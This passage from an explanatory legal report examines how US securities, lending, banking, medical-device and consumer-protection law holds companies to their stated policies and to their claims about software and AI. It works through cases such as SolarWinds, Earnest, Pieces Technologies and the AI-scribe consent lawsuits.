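In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims over the Security Statement to proceed. Taking the SEC's allegations as true, he wrote that SolarWinds "fell way short of even basic requirements of corporate cybersecurity health" (McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*). Security was central to winning and keeping customers, so the statement could matter to investors. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds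 and CISO*, the judge also found enough evidence of Brown's scienter and attributed it to the company.

SolarWinds had written the page mainly for customers, but the court still accepted that "false statements on public websites" can support liability to investors (Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. SolarWinds Update*). Securities law could apply in the same way to a hospital company's page for patients or a technology company's AI policy.

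Other parts of the case failed. The judge considered SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts too general, and found its December 2020 disclosures about the attack adequate. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak passwords violated a statute requiring "internal accounting controls", holding that the statute concerns financial accounting and that the SEC could not use it to police cybersecurity in general. The statute would presumably be just as hard to use against a company with poor controls over an AI system.

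The court never decided whether the Security Statement was false. The parties reported a settlement in principle in July 2025 (Inside Privacy, *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*), but that November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the dismissal as an exercise of discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". SolarWinds paid the SEC nothing, although it had already agreed to pay $26 million to settle a separate suit by investors.

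Industry leaders had feared that the SEC's approach would discourage security staff from recording problems honestly, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The worry is reasonable, because the company's self-assessment became evidence against it. But the low scores were damaging mainly because they contradicted what the company told customers on its website. SolarWinds could have avoided much of the problem by removing or correcting its claims about passwords and access.

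### Claims about algorithms and AI

The SEC has also compared companies' claims about their software with how the software worked. Betterment, an automated investment adviser, offered a service that sold investments at a loss to reduce clients' taxes. It told clients that its software checked their accounts every day for chances to do this. For some clients, it changed the software to check every other day without correcting that statement. The SEC also found coding errors and an undisclosed constraint in the program. These problems affected more than 25,000 accounts between 2016 and 2019 and cost clients about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty in 2023 without admitting or denying the findings.

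This case is the closest to how commitments ordinarily become outdated, because the company changed its software without updating the description. The SEC could act without proving intent to deceive because investment advisers owe their clients a duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and negligence is enough for some violations of that act.

In 2024 the SEC settled with two other advisers over claims about AI. Delphia said that it used clients' personal data to help its AI choose investments, but it could not do this. It admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making the claim until 2023. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and could not support the claim. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, amounts that might be too small to deter a larger firm.

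Presto Automation told investors that its voice system for drive-through restaurants eliminated the need for human order-taking. The SEC found in January 2025 that the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. Presto's later filings had indicated that workers outside the restaurants helped with more than 70% of orders. The SEC also found that Presto had failed to disclose that another firm supplied the speech technology in its early units. The SEC imposed no penalty, citing Presto's cooperation and poor financial condition.

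The largest alleged gap between claims and practice was at Nate, a private company whose shopping app was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025 prosecutors and the SEC accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million while claiming automation rates above 90%, when the real rate was effectively zero and contract workers completed purchases by hand. Prosecutors also said he restricted employees' access to the real figures. If proven, that would be strong evidence of scienter, because an honest founder would have little reason to hide a rate he believed to be high.

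Automation rates make good evidence because a company's own logs can establish them, provided everyone agrees on what counts as automated. If a worker corrects one item in an order otherwise handled by software, Presto might call the order automated, while an investor calculating labor costs might not. To make its commitment precise, a company would need to state how it counts such cases.

### Investment advisers must follow written policies

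Investment advisers also have an obligation that comes unusually close to a duty to follow their own documents. SEC Rule 206(4)-7, adopted in 2003, requires registered advisers to "adopt and implement" written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act. An adviser that writes a good policy but ignores it has not implemented it. Advisers must also review these policies every year and appoint a chief compliance officer.

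The rule doesn't mention AI, but it applies to algorithms that advisers use. Two Sigma, a large investment firm that trades with computer models, knew by 2019 that its staff could change some models without proper authorization. According to the SEC, it didn't fix the weakness until 2023. Meanwhile, an employee altered more than a dozen models, causing clients' funds to make investments they otherwise would not have made. The SEC charged the firm with failing to adopt and implement adequate written policies, among other violations. In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. It had already repaid clients $165 million.

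A case under this rule is simpler for a regulator than a fraud case. The SEC can compare the adviser's records with the text of the policy, without having to find a client who read it or show that it affected a share price. But the rule covers only policies meant to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act, so breaking an unrelated promise, such as a pledge to limit the electricity used by AI models, would not normally violate it. Clients cannot sue for damages under the rule, and it does not apply to most companies that use AI, because they are not investment advisers.

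### People and harms that securities law leaves out

Only people who bought or sold securities can sue for damages under Rule 10b-5. Someone who decided not to buy because of a false statement cannot sue under it, and neither can a shareholder who just kept her shares. In the Massey case, the $265 million went to investors, and the miners' families had to rely on other claims even though the statements were about the miners' safety. Likewise, a patient who owned shares in her insurer could recover only her investment loss under this rule.

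Even shareholders can have trouble connecting a loss to a broken commitment. People who bought BP shares before the Deepwater Horizon spill argued that BP had understated the risk of a disaster, and they wanted to recover the entire fall in the price after the spill. The appeals court refused to let them sue as a class because some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk (600 Camp's *Class certification rulings about Deepwater Horizon*). It approved a class of people who bought after the spill began, when BP was allegedly understating how much oil was leaking. Their expert could estimate how much that understatement had raised the price. BP settled with this class for $175 million.

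General statements are also hard to link to a change in share price. Goldman Sachs told investors that it had "extensive procedures and controls" to deal with conflicts of interest. Its shares fell when the SEC accused it of a specific conflict in a mortgage deal. In 2023 the Second Circuit ended the investors' class action because the general statements did not match the specific news closely enough to show that they had affected the price. A lab or insurer that describes its AI controls in broad terms could use the same argument, even if its practice was much worse than investors assumed.

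Shareholders may have no private remedy if the share price never moves. Suppose an insurer says that physicians review every denial, a newspaper proves that they don't, and investors ignore the story because the shortcut saves money. Shareholders would have no loss to recover. The SEC could still bring a case, but the insurer would point to the steady price as evidence that the statement was immaterial.

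Investors in private companies usually cannot use the presumption of reliance, because there is no public market for the shares, so each has to show that the company's statement influenced its decision to invest. A venture fund that asked for the automation rate before investing, and kept a record of the answer, could show this fairly easily. A fund that invested mainly because a well-known competitor had done so might not be able to.

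## Lending: checking stated credit policies and reasons against the model

Investors can sue only over statements a company has made, so a cautious company can reduce its risk by saying little. A US lender that refuses credit, however, must give the applicant its reasons. If those reasons don't match what its model did, the lender has normally broken the law, whether or not anyone meant to mislead the applicant.

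### What a refusal notice must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to banks and other lenders. A lender that refuses a completed application normally has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which either gives the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* notes that citing the lender's "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason.

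The duty applies to the explanation, not to the quality of the decision. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without explaining why it matters or how long would have been enough. A notice can also be accurate even if the factor it lists is a poor predictor of default.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex algorithms in *Circular 2022-03* (2022) and concluded that a lender may not use one if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The circular only interpreted existing law, so ECOA and Regulation B still apply, and neither exempts models that are hard to explain. But anyone making this argument must now rely on the regulation itself, and the withdrawal suggests that the CFPB is less eager to make it.

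### Testing a notice against the model

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 620. Its model gives one applicant 580, and an employee picks two reasons for the denial from a standard checklist: insufficient income and the applicant's short time in her job. An examiner obtains the applicant's data and the version of the model that scored her, then compares her points with other people's.

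| Factor | Her points | Average, applicants just above the cutoff | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent overdrafts | 70 | 115 | 125 |
| Credit card balances | 110 | 115 | 170 |
| Income | 150 | 148 | 155 |
| Time in current job | 120 | 118 | 121 |
| Length of credit history | 130 | 126 | 130 |
| Total | 580 | 622 | 701 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she scored 45 points lower on overdrafts and 5 lower on card balances, but slightly higher on income and time in her job, the two reasons listed on her notice. The examiner can confirm this by rescoring her with different inputs. With 115 points for overdrafts, she would reach 625 and get the loan, but with an average applicant's income and time in the job, she would reach only 586.

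A single wrong notice might be a clerical or electronic error, which Regulation B excuses if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent it, though the lender must still correct the notice. The examiner would therefore repeat the comparison on a sample of refusals. If overdrafts are the largest factor in 300 of 1,000 refusals but appear on none of the notices, the checklist probably doesn't include them.

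This test depends on old records. Lenders generally have to keep a consumer's application, and the recorded information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after telling her the result. The regulation doesn't expressly mention the model, but without the version that scored her, the examiner could only estimate what it did.

### Why attribution methods disagree

The table's last column compares her with all applicants and gives a different main reason. She lost 60 points on card balances and 55 on overdrafts, so card balances come first. Both calculations are correct, but they compare her with different groups. Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender may use either comparison, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender's notice is wrong under both comparisons, because she lost at most 6 points on income and time in the job combined.

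The disagreement gets worse with machine-learning models, which often don't assign a fixed number of points to each factor. Analysts then use attribution methods to estimate how much each factor contributed. Suppose a model deducts 40 points for having both high card balances and recent overdrafts, but nothing for having only one of them. It also deducts 30 points for a short credit history, so an applicant with all three problems loses 70 points.

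One method removes each problem in turn and scores the applicant again. Removing either the balances or the overdrafts restores 40 points, so the method attributes 40 to each and ranks credit history last. Another common method, Shapley values, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. It splits the 40 points into 20 for balances and 20 for overdrafts, so credit history ranks first with 30. Factors that move together, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, cause similar trouble, because changing one alone can produce an applicant who couldn't exist.

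A lender could exploit this by choosing whichever method gives the least embarrassing reasons. Requiring it to choose a method in advance and use it for everyone would make this harder. For an examiner, a notice is weak evidence of a violation if it names the second-largest factor instead of the largest, but strong evidence if it names factors on which the applicant did well, because no reasonable method would support those reasons.

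### Earnest's missing reasons

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged in its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement announced in July 2025, that Earnest, a private student loan company, had a checklist with this problem. Earnest denied the allegations. According to the settlement, employees who refused an applicant chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked educational factors that the company's models scored, including the average loan default rate associated with the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that failed, an employee had to work out why the underwriting model had refused someone without seeing how it had reached its decision.

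The attorney general also compared Earnest's internal policies with its practice. A written policy allowed only a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 ordinary underwriters could override the model on both approvals and prices. UnitedHealth's reviewers, by contrast, allegedly could not depart from the program. Another Earnest policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certification.

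Applicants would not normally have seen these policies, but the attorney general alleged that failing to follow them was unfair or deceptive under the state's general consumer protection statute. Part of the argument was that consumers reasonably expected Earnest to have adequate safeguards because it advertised its underwriting technology. If courts accepted this argument, states could enforce many internal policies that customers never read. But Earnest settled, so no court ruled on it, and the case also rested on other alleged failures, such as not testing the models for unequal effects on different groups.

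Other allegations did not depend on whether the notices were accurate. The attorney general said that Earnest's use of the college default rate, which ended in 2017, penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023 the company also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card.

Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million, which the attorney general can use for consumers or for other public purposes. It must keep an inventory of its underwriting models, test them every year for fair lending problems, and record the inputs and the model's prediction for each application. It must also set up an oversight team and have a way to check that every reason on every notice is accurate. The company must review its own compliance within 180 days, report the results, and then report annually for three years. A state court can enforce the settlement,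 and the required records make any future gap between Earnest's stated policies or reasons and its models much easier to prove.

### Hello Digit's overdraft guarantee

A promise about results is easier to check than a reason for a decision. Hello Digit, a savings app, used an algorithm to move money out of customers' checking accounts. The company told customers the tool "never transfers more than you can afford" and guaranteed it would not cause overdrafts. In an August 2022 order, the CFPB found that the tool routinely caused overdrafts (summarized in *Hello Digit, LLC*, 2022). The CFPB also said the company broke its promise to make up for its mistakes and kept part of the interest that should have gone to customers.

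The company had to pay a $2.7 million penalty and repay customers at least $68,145, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB enters into consent order with fintech company* (2022). The penalty was about 40 times the minimum repayment. The CFPB enforces a ban on deception much like the FTC's, but it can impose a penalty for a first violation.

You can test a guarantee like this from bank statements, without inspecting the algorithm. Suppose a customer has $90, the app moves $40 into savings, and a $70 bill arrives the next day. She is overdrawn by $20, but without the transfer she would have had $20 left. Her statements show that the transfer caused the overdraft, whatever the algorithm had predicted.

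### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks have internal policies on how they build and check models, and federal supervisors have influenced those policies through guidance since at least 1997. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the current version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in April 2026 together with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

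A bank that follows the guidance keeps an inventory of its models and documents their design, their limits and any exceptions to its rules. Before using a model, it normally has experts validate it by examining the assumptions and testing the results. The experts need enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed. The bank then monitors the model's performance. For example, if the model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default but 5% do, the bank should find out why and may need to adjust the model. The same principles apply to a model bought from a vendor, even if the vendor won't share the code. Where internal audit takes part, it checks whether staff follow the policies.

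The guidance covers statistical models and conventional machine learning, which includes most credit scoring, but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own). In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for public input on how banks use these systems.

In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The name is the government's new term for AI, taken from an executive order. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, including those that make credit decisions. For instance, it suggests that a bank document what a system may do and when a person must review its work. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards either.

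### When a bank breaks its own model policy

The agencies stated in April that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". But in a footnote they kept their power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't formally criticize a bank for ignoring its own policy without connecting the breach to such a violation or practice.

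The OCC and FDIC have since specified what that connection requires in a rule called *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), which took effect on November 2, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). A "matter requiring attention" is a formal criticism that goes to the bank's board and that the bank must correct. Examiners can issue one for a substantive violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances or that they could reasonably expect to do so. They can direct a bank to correct lesser violations without issuing one. If a weakness in a bank's policies meets neither test, they can only make a suggestion, called a "supervisory observation".

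Suppose a bank's policy requires independent validation every year, but nobody has validated its main credit model for three years.

| What else the examiner finds | Probable response |
|---|---|
| The model still predicts defaults well | Supervisory observation |
| The model predicted $80 million in losses, but the bank is heading for $200 million and has little capital to spare | Matter requiring attention, and possibly an enforcement order |
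| Refusal notices regularly give the wrong reasons | Matter requiring attention for a pattern of violations |

The last finding doesn't require harm to the bank. Under the rule, a violation is substantive if it is widespread or has more than a minimal effect on customers, and the agencies count applicants as customers. However, the CFPB, not the OCC or FDIC, examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets for compliance with ECOA. At the large banks the model-risk guidance is mainly meant for, an OCC examiner who noticed false reasons would probably have to refer the matter to the CFPB.

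Some commenters on the proposed rule argued that weak policies are an early warning of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. The commenters seem to have the better argument on credit models, because borrowers can take years to default, and a missed validation may be the only sign of a problem until then. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop the higher threshold for criticism, citing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

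*OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) explains that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance. State examiners have their own powers. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions about AI for examiners to use.

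### Confidential findings and lenders that aren't banks

The public seldom learns what bank examiners find, because their reports and formal criticisms are confidential and a bank generally may not release them without the agency's permission. Final enforcement orders are usually public, but most criticism never leads to one. A plaintiff can ask for the confidential material, but courts recognize a privilege that protects examiners' opinions in particular. She has a better chance of getting the bank's own validation reports and model records through discovery.

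The model-risk guidance doesn't cover nonbank lenders, although ECOA and consumer protection law still apply to them. The CFPB can examine some of them, including private student lenders. Many others get a close inspection only if a regulator investigates them, as Massachusetts did with Earnest.

Refused applicants can sue under ECOA for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but they first have to suspect that the stated reasons are false. The applicant in the example might suspect this because her income and time in the job were ordinary. Someone with a low income who received the same notice would probably believe it, even if overdrafts were the real reason.

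## Medicine: hospital policies, device procedures and accuracy claims

Borrowers who are refused a loan get written reasons they can question, but patients seldom learn how a hospital checks its AI tools, because hospitals keep the rules for those checks in internal policies. A patient who sues for negligence can usually obtain the policies and show them to a jury, even though the hospital never promised her it would follow them. She must still prove that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury.

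### How a hospital's bylaws reached a jury

In November 1960 Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game. A doctor on emergency call at an Illinois hospital put it in a plaster cast. Darling's toes became swollen and dark, then cold. One witness said the stench in his room was the worst he had smelled since World War II. After two weeks Darling moved to another hospital, where a surgeon eventually had to amputate the leg eight inches below the knee.

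Darling settled with the doctor and went to trial against the hospital. The hospital argued that it owed him only the care that hospitals in its area customarily gave. His lawyers cited state licensing regulations, national accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws, and argued that breaking any of these made the hospital liable. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois took a position between the two. It said the documents "performed much the same function as did evidence of custom". They helped the jury decide what was feasible and what the hospital knew or should have known, but did not conclusively determine the standard of care.

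The court upheld a $110,000 judgment, holding that the jury could reasonably have blamed the nurses for checking the leg's circulation too rarely, or the hospital for not requiring a consultation. A patient harmed by an AI tool can therefore sue the hospital over how it supervised the tool's use, as well as the doctor who relied on it.

### Why a policy does not set the standard

Most US courts similarly treat a breach of an internal policy as evidence of negligence, but they don't let the policy define reasonable care. They usually reason that an organization shouldn't be worse off for setting a standard above the legal minimum. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle relied on the store's employee manual. The trial judge told the jury that breaches of the manual tended to show what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered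 a new trial, because a company may ask more of its staff than the law requires. Virginia's courts have traditionally gone further and kept juries from seeing private rules.

A plaintiff can strengthen this evidence by showing that other hospitals have the same rule. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Johnson v. St. Bernard Hospital* (1979), an expert witness said he knew the community's standard of care from hospital bylaws. A rule that most hospitals share is much better evidence of what reasonable care requires than a single hospital's policy, which shows what that hospital chose to do.

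The argument about aiming high is persuasive when a policy goes beyond usual practice. If a hospital requires two clinicians to check every AI-drafted note and one of them skips a check, a jury could easily find that a single careful check was enough. The argument is much weaker when the policy only records what careful clinicians already do.

### When a doctor signs an AI-drafted note unread

Many hospitals use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Suppose a hospital's policy requires a clinician to check every draft. A patient tells her doctor that she is allergic to penicillin, the draft leaves this out, and the doctor signs it four seconds after opening it. A month later a colleague relies on the note and prescribes penicillin, which nearly kills her.

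The policy helps her in the two ways the Illinois court described. It shows that the hospital knew drafts could be wrong and thought checking them was feasible. The hospital could say the policy asked for more than the minimum, but this would be hard to believe, since doctors are responsible for the notes they sign however they produce them. She would normally still need an expert to tell the jury that a reasonable doctor reads a note before signing it.

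Research on the tools would also make it hard for the hospital to call the error unforeseeable. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Failures were concentrated in allergy and medication information, invented patient identities, and physical examinations recorded for telephone calls. AI models flagged possible errors, and a panel of AI models tried to refute them. Two clinicians checked samples and upheld 32 of 33. The scribes had no access to patient records, which many hospitals would give them. The rate was 24.8% after excluding the invented identities and dates that a record would have prevented.

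Her claim against the hospital itself would be stronger if the hospital left doctors no time to follow the policy. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 332 physicians in which a scribe cut the average time spent on a note from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes. Spending one more minute checking each note would use up that saving. If the hospital had already filled the saved time with extra appointments, it would have encouraged doctors to skip the check. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a small group of clinicians who edited drafts very little, though they may still have read them.

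Causation is the hospital's best defense. It could argue that even a doctor who had read the whole draft would have overlooked the missing allergy. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that clinicians may be less likely to notice missing information than a visible mistake. The argument seems weak if the doctor signed the note minutes after the patient told him about the allergy, but better if he signed it at the end of a long day. Her lawyer might then ask why the hospital let doctors leave their notes until the evening.

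### Device makers must follow their own procedures

A hospital can drop a policy that no law requires, but medical device makers have less freedom. Since February 2, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied quality rules that incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Manufacturers must write and follow procedures, including ones for design changes, complaints and corrective action. The FDA's earlier rules imposed much the same duty.

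Suppose a company makes a program that detects strokes on brain scans. Its procedure requires staff to test each new version on 2,000 stored scans before release. An FDA inspector picks ten updates and finds no test records for three of them. She can cite this on a Form 483, the list of observations inspectors give a company at the end of an inspection. She would typically identify the procedure, describe what it requires and list the updates without records. She doesn't have to show that the new versions performed worse or harmed anyone.

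A Form 483 is not a final decision. If the company's response is inadequate, the FDA can send a warning letter, which it normally publishes, and in serious cases it can ask a court to stop sales. By law a device is "adulterated" if its maker violates the quality rules, even if the device works perfectly. Deleting the procedure would not protect the company, because the FDA would then cite it for having none. The company could write an easier procedure, perhaps with 500 scans, but it would have to justify that number.

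This duty resembles the SEC's rule requiring investment advisers to implement their written policies. Inspectors also have better evidence under the FDA's new rules, which removed an exemption that had generally kept a manufacturer's internal audit reports out of inspections. If the company's auditor had reported the three missing tests, the inspector could now read that report.

Some AI devices come with a further written commitment. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes to a model, including how it will test them. It can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. If it skips the planned tests for a change, it must apply again to make that change.

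Patients can't sue to enforce the FDA's rules. A patient harmed by the stroke program might still use the inspector's findings as evidence in a negligence or product liability case, although federal law preempts many such claims over the highest-risk devices.

### Clinical software outside device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including administrative software for tasks such as billing, scheduling and determining eligibility for benefits. The definition also generally excludes programs that only store or display patient records, and it excludes many of the programs that insurers use in coverage decisions.

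Software that advises health professionals is excluded from the definition of a medical device only if it doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings, and lets professionals review the basis for its advice so that they don't have to rely mainly on the program. A program that finds fractures on X-rays is therefore a device, while one that suggests an antibiotic and shows the doctor the guideline and lab results behind the suggestion probably isn't.

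Companies generally market AI scribes as documentation tools that need no FDA clearance. That position is harder to defend if the scribe also proposes diagnoses that the doctor never mentioned. A scribe outside device regulation can cause serious harm, as in the penicillin example, but no FDA inspector will check whether its maker tests new versions. Hospitals then depend heavily on what the maker tells them about accuracy.

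### The error rate that Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's announcement of a settlement with the company (2024). The attorney general investigated under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection statute, and concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement did not give an error rate of its own or explain how investigators reached this conclusion.

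Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*) that the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates, and that the industry had no common system for classifying these errors by severity. The second point is fair, but it doesn't help the company much, because without a common system a hospital can't interpret the figure unless the company defines "severe".

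In an earlier announcement, in August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, and said that it guaranteed its low rate by contract. The later figure, 0.001%, is 100 times lower. The product may have improved, or the company may have counted differently. Confusing 0.001 with 0.001% would also produce exactly this difference. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rates apply to whole summaries, there would be up to about 5,400 severe errors at the earlier rate and 54 at the later one.

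The settlement requires Pieces to explain what any accuracy figure it advertises means and how the company calculated it. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Hospitals might then know that an auditor agreed with the figure without knowing what counts as severe. Pieces must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and the data or models it used for training, and it may not misrepresent the product's accuracy or its testing methods.

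Pieces paid no fine, although Texas law allowed penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). The duties run until 2029, and the state monitors the company periodically (Rangel, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, 2024). Pieces said the state could end the agreement after one year if the company asked. While the agreement is in force, a breach would count as initial evidence that Pieces had violated the statute. Smarter Technologies, another Dallas company, bought Pieces in September 2025.

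### How many notes would support one error in 100,000

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its product makes fewer than one severe error per 100,000 notes. It checks a random sample and finds no severe errors. The sample is large enough if a product that makes exactly one severe error per 100,000 notes would have at most a 5% chance of making none in a sample of that size.

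At that rate, each note has a 0.99999 chance of being free of severe errors, so the chance that *n* notes are all clean is 0.99999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 299,600, so the company would need to check roughly 300,000 notes, and more if it found any errors.

| Severe errors found | Notes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 300,000 |
| 1 | About 474,000 |
| 2 | About 630,000 |

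Checking 300,000 notes would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work, if each note took 92 minutes. That is how long a trained clinician needed on average to label the errors in one AI-generated summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern*. A clinician looking only for severe errors could work faster but would probably miss some, and if checkers miss half of them, the company needs twice as many notes. Testing the earlier claim of 1 in 1,000 would require only about 3,000 notes.

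Disproving the claim takes much less work. If a hospital checked 1,000 randomly chosen notes and found two severe errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because at the advertised rate this would happen in only about one in 20,000 such samples.

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what to count. The error rate could refer to notes, sentences or individual facts. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites an evaluation that found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. If errors occurred independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. The rate also depends on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI reviewer the same possible errors twice, and it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A company that wants a defensible figure should write down its definition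 of a severe error before counting.

### Consent statements in Sharp's medical records

Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego hospital and clinic group, began using an AI scribe made by Abridge in April 2025. Jose Saucedo, a patient, read the notes from his July appointment and learned that the clinic had recorded it. Saucedo's lawsuit, which de Marco (2025) covered in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, alleges that the tool automatically wrote in charts that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", though Saucedo says nobody asked him.

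He sued in California state court on behalf of himself and other patients. His claims rest on state privacy laws that require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, and require a provider to get written permission before sharing identifiable medical information with certain outside companies. These laws would apply equally to a hidden tape recorder. He wants damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. The lawsuit cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to ArcaMax, and estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. At one violation per patient, the total would exceed $500 million. Sharp declined to comment on the litigation.

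A consent statement in a chart would normally help the hospital, because staff usually write it when the patient agrees. But it is very weak evidence if software adds it to every note. The best evidence would be the recording, which would show whether the clinician had asked for consent. However, the clinic allegedly told Saucedo that the vendor would delete his recording after about a month. A patient may also have trouble getting a copy before suing. The American Medical Association reports in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to these recordings.

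Abridge gives clinicians a script for asking permission, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. If Sharp received the script and didn't use it, the script would show that asking was feasible, much as the bylaws did in *Darling*.

The case was still open in April 2026, when patients sued two other California health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also concerns recordings made without informed consent. In November a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over the same tool, alleging that Abridge used the conversations to improve its products. Van Alstin reports in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that the hospital strongly disputes this.

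### False certification to government payers

Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health programs, pay for care based on claims that hospitals and doctors submit. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim, or causes someone else to, owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 per claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so an employee who knows that a written certification is false has a strong incentive to report it.

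A claim for payment can be false even if the hospital delivered the service. It may expressly certify compliance with a rule that the hospital is breaking, or it may only imply compliance. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for particular kinds of therapy and staff, but many of the staff allegedly lacked the required qualifications or supervision. The Supreme Court held that an implied certification can create liability if the claim makes specific representations about the service and is misleading because it omits the provider's violation of an important requirement.

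The violation must also be material to the government's decision to pay, which the Court called a demanding standard. If the government regularly pays claims despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation is immaterial. So a hospital would not normally violate the act just by ignoring its own policy of checking AI-drafted notes. Falsely stating that a patient agreed to a recording would probably not be enough either, unless the government made such consent important to payment.

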